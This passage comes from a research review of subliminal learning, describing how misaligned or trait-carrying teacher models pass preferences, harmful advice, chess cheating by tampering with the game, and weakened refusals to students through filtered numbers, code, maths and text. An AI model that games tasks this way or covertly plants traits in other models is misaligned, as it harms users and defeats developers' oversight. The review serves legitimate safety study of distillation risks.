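Zhang and Chen built a realistic version of the input that transfers nothing. They trained a teacher that recognised digits and clothing to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the teacher's clean version and matched only its digit outputs on digit images. A small convolutional network, a type designed for images, learned almost none of the confusion. A narrow network of a simpler type confused the two at about 41% of the teacher's rate, and wider versions did so less. How much of a trait passes to the student depends on how much the change behind it also alters the outputs the student trains on.

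### From one step to a language model

The derivation covers one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. After the first step, the student has left the shared starting point, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) measured the alignment throughout training in a digit experiment like the one above. Over 100 runs, the gradient that made the student match the spare outputs also pointed toward better digit recognition at 78% of steps. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, but this was enough to bring the student to 55.3% accuracy.

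They then removed the aligned part of the gradient from each step. Accuracy fell to chance (10.1%), while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. In this small network, a weak but persistent alignment therefore causes the transfer. Zhang and Chen found that as they increased the size of the teacher's change, the student's performance first rose and then fell, because the approximation around the starting weights breaks down when the teacher has moved too far from them.

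Language models also depart from the assumptions in their loss and training method. A student that learns from sampled text minimises the sequence loss from the first section rather than a squared error. For a small step, the inner product is still at least zero when averaged over everything the teacher might write, but a single sample can make it negative, and filtering changes the average. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on all the weights, whereas these students usually train with LoRA and an optimiser that rescales each weight's step.

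The derivation's most awkward gap is that it doesn't cover the number experiment itself. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025), a blog post on work in progress, points out that the cat prompt does not change the teacher's weights, so $\Delta_T$ is zero and the derivation predicts nothing. A fine-tuned teacher fits the assumptions better, yet when Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on 400 questions and answers about loving cats, its student named cats only 19.2% of the time, less than the student of a prompted teacher. The derivation also gives no way to predict which traits will pass or how strongly. It proves that clean data can carry a trait under idealised conditions, but whether a particular language model passes on a particular trait has to be tested by experiment.

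If transfer depends on which parts of the model the training inputs use, some kinds of prompt should work better than others, and this prediction does seem to carry over. Li and colleagues kept the cat-loving teacher and varied only the prompts. The student named cats 90.8% of the time after training on numbers, 63.1% after short replies to random words, and 34.3% after answers to medical questions. They removed only replies that mentioned cats by name, so other hints could have slipped through, but those would have raised the medical figure. They attribute the differences to random inputs reaching more of the model than text on a single subject does. A simpler possibility is that the teacher can write almost any number but has little choice in how it answers a medical question.

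### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

The derivation does not identify which parts of the text carry the trait. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed an answer, which Morgulis and Hewitt summarise. A language model computes scores for as many as 128,000 tokens from an internal vector of only a few thousand numbers, so it cannot set every score independently. Raising the score of "owl" also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens, which Zur and colleagues call entangled with it. Hadley and Gultepe give "087" as an example. A teacher that favours owls would write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would also raise its score for "owl".

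This account has serious problems. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) restricted training to tokens that were not entangled with the trait, and Blank and colleagues report that the trait still passed to the student. Blank and colleagues also note that a student that prefers cats never names cats as its *least* favourite animal. If training had merely made the word "cat" more likely, the word should appear in those answers too. The shuffling result also counts against the account, since a shuffled list contains the same numbers as the original.

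Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. At most positions, the instructions and the text so far largely determine the next token. At a few, several tokens are about equally good, and the teacher's trait determines which one it picks. After the same opening numbers, a cat-loving teacher might favour 432 and an owl-loving one 678. According to Nief and colleagues' summary of the result, leaving divergence tokens out of the training loss eliminates the effect, although they make up only a small fraction of the data. In code, the choice between two equally good variable names could carry a trait in the same way.

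Experiments that varied the randomness of the teacher's sampling fit this explanation. Hadley and Gultepe report that Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, so transfer does not require the teacher to occasionally choose unlikely tokens. Nief and colleagues found that this deterministic teacher worked best for cats, while a more random one worked better for eagles. They suggest that a teacher that strongly prefers one number at a divergence token should write that number every time, whereas a preference spread over several numbers shows up only in varied samples. They also found that the random seed used to generate the data affected transfer much more than the seed used for training, as one would expect if a few positions in the data cause most of the transfer.

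There is fairly strong evidence that the signal is in the divergence tokens, but it does not explain why learning to write 432 in one place would make a student model prefer cats.

### A single steering vector

Blank and colleagues offer a mechanism. They argue that the cat prompt acts on the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that training on the numbers gives the student a similar vector. To test this they define two vectors. Both use the residual stream $h$, the set of running values that each layer of the model reads and adds to, measured at the point where the answer begins. With $x$ for a number prompt, $s_{\text{trait}}$ for the cat prompt, $s_{\text{neutral}}$ for a neutral system prompt and $\oplus$ for joining two pieces of text, the definitions are

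$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{trait}} \oplus x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}} \oplus x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}} \oplus x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}} \oplus x)\big].$$

The teacher vector is the average shift that the cat prompt causes in the untouched model. The student vector is the average shift that fine-tuning causes when no cat prompt is present. During training, the student vector became steadily more similar to the teacher vector. In a control student trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

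Two vectors could be similar without either of them causing anything, so Blank and colleagues added and removed each one.

| Vector | Add it to the untouched model (is it sufficient?) | Remove it (is it necessary?) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher vector, while writing the numbers | Students trained on the numbers acquire the trait, with no cat prompt involved | Students of a prompted teacher acquire almost none of the trait |
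| Student vector, while answering questions | The model expresses the trait significantly more often | The trained student loses more than half of its trait behaviour |

These results held in two models, and also when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

On this account, numbers can carry a preference for cats. Adding a vector to a model's activations has some meaningful effects, such as more talk of cats, and others peculiar to that model, such as slightly different choices of number. The filter removes only the meaningful effects. A student with the same internals as the teacher can reproduce the number choices by learning the vector, and it then acquires the preference too. The derivation may also apply to a prompted teacher after all, because adding a fixed vector at some layer is equivalent to changing that layer's constant terms. A prompt that acts like a vector therefore acts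 like a change of weights.

The teacher vector also helps explain why some traits fail to pass. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the untouched Qwen model named the animal when steered with the teacher vector, and how often a student named it after training on the numbers. The two rates had a correlation of 0.752. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences reached the student. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the preference did not pass after two rounds of training, though it did after ten. Sixteen animals is a small sample, but the failures suggest that a prompt with no effective vector leaves the student nothing useful to learn.

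Part of the effect remains unexplained, and Blank and colleagues do not claim otherwise. In Qwen, adding the student vector to the untouched model produces a weaker preference than fine-tuning does, and removing it from the student leaves some preference behind. The cat prompt makes the teacher's numbers easier to predict, and adding the teacher vector at a single position achieved about 32% of that improvement, which gives a rough idea of how much the teacher vector explains. Blank and colleagues also found that a digit-classifying student learned nothing when it could adjust only its constant terms, so transfer in small networks probably works differently.

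### Where the single-vector account meets resistance

The clearest support for this account comes from experiments that steer the teacher directly. Morgulis and Hewitt trained a vector to make a model produce a chosen phrase, then added it to the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers. The student's activations shifted toward the same vector, most strongly at the layers where they had added it to the teacher. When they subtracted the vector instead, the shift generally reversed. They also froze a fresh model, trained a single vector on the numbers alone, and got a vector close to the original.

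That recovery did not work on numbers from prompted teachers. Hadley and Gultepe found the same in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A vector trained on a prompted teacher's numbers did not reliably transfer the preference, although LoRA students of the same teachers acquired it. When the teacher was steered instead, a vector trained on its numbers transferred the preference better than LoRA did. They conclude that a prompt changes activations at every layer and position, and that a single vector may not reproduce those changes well enough.

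Blank and colleagues computed an average shift that accounts for much of the effect, while Hadley and Gultepe trained a vector from scratch at one layer and did not find one that works. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a useful vector could exist without being the one that best predicts the numbers. Still, two groups failed to recover such a vector from prompted data, which is good evidence that the student of a prompted teacher learns something more complicated than a constant addition.

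Nief and colleagues' experiments suggest that a single vector is a good first approximation to what a student learns from its teacher's data, but probably not a complete description. At LoRA ranks below 64, the single strongest direction in the learned weight change accounts for most of the effect. But the effect also depends on context. When they trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the student named wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and only 13.0% with an empty one. In Qwen students trained under the default prompt, most of the effect remained when the LoRA change was applied only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt. The students seem to have tied the shift to words that were present throughout training.

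### Accidental links in the shared weights

Every version of the account relies on links between cats and particular numbers inside one model. Those links could reflect something the model learned, like the association between cats and nine lives, or they could be accidents of how it stores information. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* argues that they are accidents. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features have to overlap. In a toy network with 20 features and five dimensions, the student trained on every feature but one. It still reconstructed the teacher's representation of the missing feature when the overlap was heavy, but never learned that feature when there was no overlap.

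Hadley and Gultepe tested the question in full-sized models by adding random noise to the weights. For each weight matrix $W$ they set

$$W \leftarrow W + \sigma\,\mathrm{std}(W)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a matrix of independent random values from a standard normal distribution and $\mathrm{std}(W)$ is the spread of the existing weights. They used $\sigma = 0.10$ for Gemma and $0.15$ for Llama, about as much as each model could take and still follow instructions. Teacher and student were copies of the same noisy model. If transfer relied on learned associations, noise should weaken it by drowning them out. If it relied on accidental links, noise should strengthen it by creating more of them, since both models would share the new ones.

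Transfer grew stronger by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama across ten draws of the noise. The noise alone barely changed which animals the models preferred. This is the most direct evidence that meaningless structure can carry a trait, but it does not prove that such structure is responsible for transfer in an unaltered model. Noise might also make the teacher less certain of its next number, which would create more positions where the prompt can change the number it picks. Hadley and Gultepe did not try giving the teacher and student different noise, which would have shown whether the stronger transfer depends on sharing it.

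If the links are accidental, similar traits may leave different traces in the data. Hadley and Gultepe point out that there is no particular reason to expect numbers from a teacher that loves tigers to resemble numbers from one that loves lions. A developer who had learned to recognise data from one compromised teacher could not count on recognising data from the next, even if both teachers had nearly the same trait.

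## How much misalignment passes through code, mathematics and ordinary text

Experimenters have passed animal preferences to student models through code as well as numbers. It is less clear whether harmless code can also pass on misalignment, and the best measurements of misalignment transfer come from mathematics and ordinary text.

### Preferences passed through code

Blank and colleagues repeated their cat experiment with code-completion tasks from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who also supplied the insecure-code examples. Code contains ordinary words in its strings and names, so a teacher has more places to mention cats than in a list of numbers. The researchers therefore removed every completion that contained the word "cat" and had GPT-5.4-nano look for subtler references in the rest. The student still acquired the teacher's preference for cats.

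Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine animals. Their prompt asked for code only, without comments and with standard, minimal variable names. The teacher completed 11,400 tasks for each animal, and the experimenters rejected any code that contained the animal's name or that GPT-4.1 flagged as possibly referring to it. Between 3% and 11% of completions failed these checks. The cat teacher's completions failed most often, probably because the letters c-a-t also occur in words such as "concatenate". Preferences still passed to students trained on 10,000 of the remaining completions.

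Both papers show that a preference can pass through code, even when the prompt leaves the teacher little room for its own style. They give the size of this effect only in a chart.

### A gap in the evidence on misalignment

Later papers disagree about whether the original study by Cloud and colleagues showed misalignment passing through code. Askin and colleagues write that students inherited misalignment from a teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning. Egan and colleagues write that the study used code to transmit animal preferences and worked mathematics to transmit misalignment. The second account is more likely to be right, because Egan and colleagues rebuilt each task, while Askin and colleagues give a one-sentence summary that may have merged several experiments.

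No published experiment seems to have had a misaligned teacher write harmless code and then tested the student for misalignment. In related work, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn to cheat during production training. As Askin and colleagues summarise it, removing the cheating episodes from the data did not remove the misalignment that followed.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used only number sequences to pass a tendency to cheat from a teacher model to its students. The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector that made it cheat at chess. It played against a chess engine in a software environment where the only way to win was to interfere with the game, for example by overwriting the board position, and it won 90.6% of its games. Three students trained on 100,000 of the teacher's number sequences, learning to match its probabilities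 for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. They cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3% of games.

Each student played only 64 games, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the difference is too large to be noise. A harmful way of working with software can therefore pass through data that contains no software. The experimenters do not claim that this would happen in a production pipeline, where the data is larger and more varied.

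### Misaligned teachers and harmless answers

Askin and colleagues measured how much misalignment transfers from teacher models. They fine-tuned each teacher on 4,100 harmful answers to one of 12 kinds of request, each combining one of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). In one medical example, a user who has taken an antidepressant for about nine months and now feels well asks whether it is all right to stop, and the assistant encourages them to stop without seeing a doctor.

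The student started from the same aligned model as the teacher. To produce the training data, the teacher answered 240 ordinary requests five times each, on 29 subjects from cooking to politics. A judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and the experimenters dropped any that scored below 60 on either scale. This filter was much stricter than the tests, which counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

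The students were then trained by sequence, logit or on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the students generated their own answers to the same prompts. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over all 12 kinds of teacher and all 12 kinds of test request.

| Model | Teacher | Sequence distillation | On-policy distillation | Logit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
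| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.1 | 29.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 36.0 |

Sequence distillation passed on the least misalignment in all three models, which makes sense because the student gets only the tokens the teacher sampled. The on-policy result is more surprising because that student never trains on text the teacher generated. Askin and colleagues suggest this happens because the teacher scores the kind of text the student already tends to generate, so its influence falls on the kind of text the student will later produce.

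The averages combine very different results from different teachers. Among the Llama students trained by sequence distillation, those with a teacher misaligned on tutoring gave misaligned answers 41.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for those with a teacher misaligned on summarising. The teachers themselves differed even more, at 69.4% and 22.7%.

Filtered answers to ordinary questions are less clean than lists of numbers. An answer that scored 65 for alignment could still slightly favor risk, and a student model trained on hundreds of such answers might learn to favor it more strongly. The figures for sequence distillation may therefore reflect both subliminal learning and the effect of mild, visible faults in the answers.

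The extra transfer from training on the teacher's probabilities, rather than its text alone, also seems to depend on the trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill that no model could have picked up in pretraining. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered unrelated instructions. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on this text explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student trained on the text alone explained none of it.

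The result was different for counting letters, which the original model could already do a little. Training a student only on the teacher's written answers to unrelated instructions raised accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%. Sequence distillation may strengthen an existing ability more easily than it creates a new one. If so, it is well suited to passing on misalignment, because the persona experiments suggest that the base model already contains a malicious character.

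### The same teachers solving mathematics problems

Askin and colleagues then replaced the varied prompts with 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four of the teachers, which were misaligned when giving advice or critique in medicine or sport, and tested the students on the same four kinds of request. The unmodified model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of these requests and the teachers to 83.3%, with the students' rate in between.

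| Training method | Varied text | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Logit distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

A shortage of data cannot explain the lower rates for mathematics. The mathematics set had more than six times as many answers, the answers could be longer, and the students trained for about twice as many steps. Askin and colleagues suggest that misaligned behaviour has few opportunities to show in a mathematical solution, which would mean that mathematics contains fewer divergence tokens.

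The varied prompts also resemble the tests more closely than the mathematics problems do, since both the prompts and the tests ask for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries. An experiment by Egan and colleagues suggests that this resemblance affects how often a trait appears in testing. They had animal-loving teachers solve school mathematics problems and kept only solutions with the correct answer that did not mention the animal. Students trained on these solutions seldom named the animal in reply to an ordinary question. They named it more often when the question asked for reasoning and an answer in the same layout as the training data.

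The students of misaligned teachers may have a similar hidden tendency. Askin and colleagues tested them on advice and critiques, so the 25.6% could understate how misaligned they would be when a prompt looked more like a mathematics problem.

### Separating the teacher from the text

In sequence distillation, the student learns about the teacher only from text the teacher writes, so an experimenter cannot vary the text separately from the information it carries about the teacher. Logit distillation makes this possible because the teacher can supply probabilities for text from any source.

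Askin and colleagues tested whether misalignment could pass through text that the misaligned teachers had not written. They had the teachers score the correct reference solutions to 2,000 of the mathematics problems. The students gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the same number of problems came with the teachers' own filtered solutions.

The rise from 6.7% to 21.8% must come from the teachers' misalignment, even though every solution in the data was correct. If the teacher had been the untouched model, its probabilities would have matched the student's exactly at the start, so the loss would have been zero and training would have changed nothing.

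Replacing a suspect teacher's answers with verified ones removes the teacher's influence completely if the student trains only on the text. If the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities, some of the misalignment still gets through.

Changing which model wrote the training text also made little difference. With a misaligned Qwen3-14B teacher, students gave misaligned answers 62.4% of the time when the text came from a Qwen model, 59.9% when it came from an OLMo model, and 58.9% when it came from a Llama model. Those three models were misaligned in the same way as the teacher, so their text might have contributed to the transfer. But when the experimenters used answers that the aligned student had written before training, the transfer was about as strong as with the teacher's own answers.

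Another experiment paired teachers with each other's text. On four kinds of test request, students of a Qwen teacher misaligned on medical tutoring averaged 52.8% with that teacher's text and 51.7% with text from a model misaligned on sports summaries. Students of the sports-summary model averaged only 12.8% with the tutoring teacher's text. The pattern across the four tests also followed the teacher rather than the text.

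Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which kind of misalignment passes, while the data controls how much. These experiments support that conclusion well for logit distillation. It is harder to say whether it holds for sequence distillation, because the teacher then provides only the data.

### Filtering the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, misalignment might spread through harmful answers that an aligned student occasionally writes by chance. A misaligned teacher would give these answers high scores, and training would make such answers more common. If this were the whole explanation, removing the harmful answers before they could affect the weights would stop the transfer.

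Askin and colleagues tested this by using the judge to check each of the student's answers during training. They discarded any that failed the thresholds used for the teachers' answers and kept 80–85%. After three passes through the prompts, the filter had made almost no difference.

| Model | Misaligned answers without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.3% | 39.6% |
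| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 34.4% | 33.8% |

The misalignment must therefore pass through the probabilities the teacher assigns to acceptable answers. A misaligned teacher assigns slightly different probabilities to harmless wording than an aligned one does, and the student adjusts to those differences token by token.

The result from He and colleagues is relevant to code because they used on-policy distillation to train coding agents. A developer could keep only the attempts in which the student's patch passed the tests, but there is little reason to expect this to work better than the judge did, because both methods only filter the student's text. They don't change the scores that a compromised teacher gives to the text that remains.

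### Transfer ratios

A student's misalignment rate is hard to interpret without knowing how badly compromised its teacher was. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured what fraction of a teacher's change reaches the student. They weakened the teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by steering its activations at several strengths. The steered teacher answered harmless prompts drawn from a pool of 1,000, and a student learned from the answers by sequence distillation. A control student trained on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

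Let $c$ be the share of 100 harmful requests with which a model complies. König and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but the requests contain no trigger. The transfer ratio is

$$\tau = \frac{c_{\text{student}} - c_{\text{control student}}}{c_{\text{steered teacher}} - c_{\text{unsteered teacher}}}.$$

A ratio of 0 means nothing passed, and a ratio of 1 means the student changed as much as the teacher. For example, the strongest steering raised the Qwen teacher's compliance from 4% to 92%. Its student complied with 60% of requests and the control student with 6%, so $\tau = 54/88 \approx 0.61$.

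| Steering strength | Llama-2-7B-Chat teacher | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

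The share of a teacher's change that passed to its student varied in both models. A Llama teacher that complied with nearly half of the harmful requests had a student that looked almost normal, while a more strongly steered teacher passed on at least a quarter of its change. König and colleagues interpret this as a threshold that depends on how firmly the base model's safety training holds. In Qwen, the share rose steadily, without a threshold. A developer therefore cannot assume that the share measured for one teacher applies to a milder or more severe case, even with the same base model.

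The exact values are uncertain. With 100 test requests, the Llama student's 25% has a 95% confidence interval of 17.5% to 34.3%, and the small differences at weaker strengths could be noise. At the greatest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's test answers were incoherent. The experimenters removed only broken or repetitive answers from the training data and did not check the content of the rest. A teacher that no longer refuses might answer harmless questions noticeably less carefully, and the student could learn from that. The ratios are best read as measuring everything that passes through answers to harmless prompts, including anything a reader could have noticed.

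Compliance with harmful requests is also narrower than misalignment, since a student that has become more willing to help with anything might never volunteer bad advice.

The same arithmetic, with the untouched model as the baseline for both teacher and student, gives rough ratios for the Llama-3.1-8B teachers that Askin and colleagues trained. The ratio is about 0.66 with varied text and 0.25 with mathematics under sequence distillation, and about 0.85 and 0.33 under logit distillation. These figures don't include a control student trained on the untouched model's answers, so fine-tuning itself might account for part of the rise under sequence distillation.

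### What the mathematics result suggests for code

Any estimate of how much misalignment would pass through harmless code is an inference. Mathematics is the most useful starting point because, as with code, a checker can confirm the answer and strict rules limit what the teacher can write next. If code is like mathematics in this respect, it should transmit some misalignment, but less than ordinary text does. A student built from the same base model as a badly misaligned teacher might then acquire roughly a quarter of the teacher's misalignment through sequence distillation.

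Checking the answers is unlikely to reduce that share by much. Correct answers to school mathematics problems still passed on animal preferences, and correct reference solutions still passed on misalignment when the teacher supplied its probabilities. Unit tests check whether code works, much as an answer key checks mathematics, but they don't affect which of several working programs the teacher tends to write.

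Code may well leave more room for choice than mathematics does. A programmer can write the same function with a loop or a library call, check for errors early or late, and choose different variable names. The records of coding agents also contain plans, explanations and messages to the user, which are closer to the varied text that carried the most misalignment. Some pipelines also have a teacher rewrite web pages. Blank and colleagues found that a preference for tigers passed to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary instruction data, although they had told the teacher to preserve the meaning.

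Results from one kind of data are a poor guide to another, however. When Egan and colleagues had teachers summarise news stories, a preference for whales passed to the student almost completely and a preference for giraffes not at all. The giraffe preference passed strongly through lists of people's names, yet it did not pass through numbers when Blank and colleagues tried it in the same base model. The type of data therefore seems to matter as well as the trait, and a ratio taken from mathematics could be much too high or too low for code.

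Less misalignment could pass to a student trained by full fine-tuning. All the language-model students in these experiments were trained with LoRA, but developers of coding models often update every weight. Blank and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on a teacher's numbers did not increase the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal in three models. They did not test misalignment this way, but if the same holds for it, a fully fine-tuned coding model would be at less risk than the students in these experiments.

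Where any misalignment would appear is just as uncertain. Students express a trait more readily when the test resembles their training data, so a student trained on code might show it most on coding requests. But Askin and colleagues also had a model label prompts by how much room they left for a coherent harmful answer, and misaligned models gave more misaligned answers to prompts that left more room. A request to design a login system leaves much more room than a request to sort a list. An experiment on code would need to test the student on both open-ended programming tasks and plain questions, and compare it with a control student trained on code from the untouched model.

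## When teacher and student must share a base model

Most of the students described so far started from the same weights as their teachers, but developers of coding models often choose a teacher from another family. Shen and colleagues, for example, trained a Qwen model on the output of GLM models. In the original study, Cloud and colleagues reported that subliminal learning largely fails when the teacher and student come from different families. Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom worked on that study, report that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect fell almost to zero when a Qwen model was trained on data from GPT-4o.

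### Training on another family's numbers

Blank and colleagues ran the number experiment in both directions between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The table gives the share of answers that named the teacher's favourite animal.

| Student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 2.0% | 10.1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen, after training on OLMo's numbers | 1.2% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
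| OLMo, before training | 1.5% | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| OLMo, after training on Qwen's numbers | 1.7% | 13.2% | 6.2% |

No student clearly shifted toward its teacher's favorite animal. Four of the six named that animal less often than before training, perhaps because training on numbers disturbs a model's answers whatever the teacher prefers.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same for a skill, counting letters. Their teacher was a Qwen model, and a student with the same base had improved at counting after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. When Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B trained on the teacher's output, it counted correctly 9.5% of the time, against 9.3% for a control student. Nemotron was able to learn the task, since direct training on counting questions raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

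Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a small exception to the need for a shared base model. They trained two students on one million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers. Feng and colleagues note that Schrodi and colleagues also saw some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models.

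The size of that gap is hard to interpret. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer even from a Llama 3.1 teacher to a Llama 3.1 student, so Llama may learn this kind of signal poorly. But Feng and colleagues filtered the sequences only for format, so a few cat-related numbers, such as nines, could have reached both students and had the same association with cats in each.

### Why the vector does not carry over

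The steering-vector account explains why the base model matters. The number choices that remain after filtering are specific to the teacher's model, and a student with different internals has no vector for cats that reproduces them.

Blank and colleagues tested this without training any students. They computed vectors for ten traits, four animals and six emotions, separately in Qwen and OLMo. Each model then scored text that a trait-prompted model had written, once with its own vector for the trait added and once without. If $\ell_0$ is the average loss per token without the vector and $\ell_v$ the loss with it, the relative reduction is

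$$R = \frac{\ell_0 - \ell_v}{\ell_0}.$$

A positive $R$ means the vector makes the text easier to predict. For example, a drop in loss from 0.80 to 0.72 gives $R = 0.10$. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the student learning the vector only when $R$ is positive.

Each model's vectors reliably lowered the loss on its own text. The benefit was weaker and less reliable across families, and OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. An OLMo student that shifted toward cats would therefore predict the Qwen teacher's data less well, and training would push it away from the shift. The gradient derivation also suggests this, since its guarantee holds only when both models start from the same weights.

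### Siblings and other sizes

Blank and colleagues repeated the loss test with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, siblings that share a base model but differ in their later training. This time $R$ was positive in every combination, for numbers as well as ordinary text. On ordinary text, Instruct's vectors cut the loss by 61.3% on its own output and by 57.3% on Think's. The benefit across the two siblings was smaller on numbers than on ordinary text. A student could therefore probably learn from a sibling's numbers, although Blank and colleagues did not test this by training one.

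They did train students of different sizes. All of them learned from the same numbers, written by a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Qwen2.5 student | Names cats before training | Names cats after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 7B (same as the teacher) | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The five models come from the same developer and release, yet only the 7B student acquired the preference. The teacher and student must therefore share a pretraining run. Models of different sizes start from different random weights, so an accidental link between cats and a particular number in one model is unlikely to recur in another.

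Nobody seems to have tested a common case that falls between these, in which a developer trains an existing model on a very large amount of further text or code before using it as a student. Fine-tuning as heavy as OLMo's does not break the link, at least by the loss test, but much longer training might.

### LoRA rank

Even with a shared base model, transfer can disappear when the developer changes how the student trains. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct students at different LoRA ranks on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. They trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant, and tested the students under three prompts. Before training, the model named wolves 8.9% of the time.

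| LoRA rank | Default Qwen prompt | Empty prompt | ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |

Under the matching prompt, the preference rose with LoRA rank up to 32, then fell. Preferences for other animals peaked at different ranks, such as rank 8 for cats. Full fine-tuning did not pass on any preference. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and an unstable way for traits to spread.

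Feng and colleagues showed that the rise in transfer at low ranks came from the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, which was too small for the lowest-rank students, so those students barely moved toward the trait. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately at each rank, the rise disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256.

With tuning, preferences for rabbits and frogs also transferred strongly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at rank 1. Blank and colleagues had found that neither preference transferred in that model and attributed this to the lack of an effective steering vector. The training settings now seem like the better explanation, at least for these two animals. A preference for leopards still did not transfer reliably.

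### Full fine-tuning and the amount of data

The null result for full fine-tuning also depends on dataset size. A fully fine-tuned student trained on 25,800 number sequences named cats 3% of the time, against 87% for a rank-1 LoRA student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank that Feng and colleagues tested passed on the preference strongly. When the preference was for owls, a fully fine-tuned student named them 86% of the time after one million sequences.

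The additional sequences have to be new. Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 sequences. The preference kept rising slowly, but at the higher ranks it stayed below the level produced by two passes over 25,800 different sequences.

Their explanation is that when a student has many adjustable weights and few examples, it can memorise each list separately without necessarily shifting toward cats. Each new list adds to what it would have to memorise, until a single shift toward cats, which makes all the lists slightly more predictable, becomes the simpler solution. A low-rank student has less room for memorising, so it reaches that point with less data.

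If this is right, other ways of holding a student back should also strengthen the trait. Feng and colleagues tested a standard one, weight decay, which shrinks every trained weight a little after each step:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta.$$

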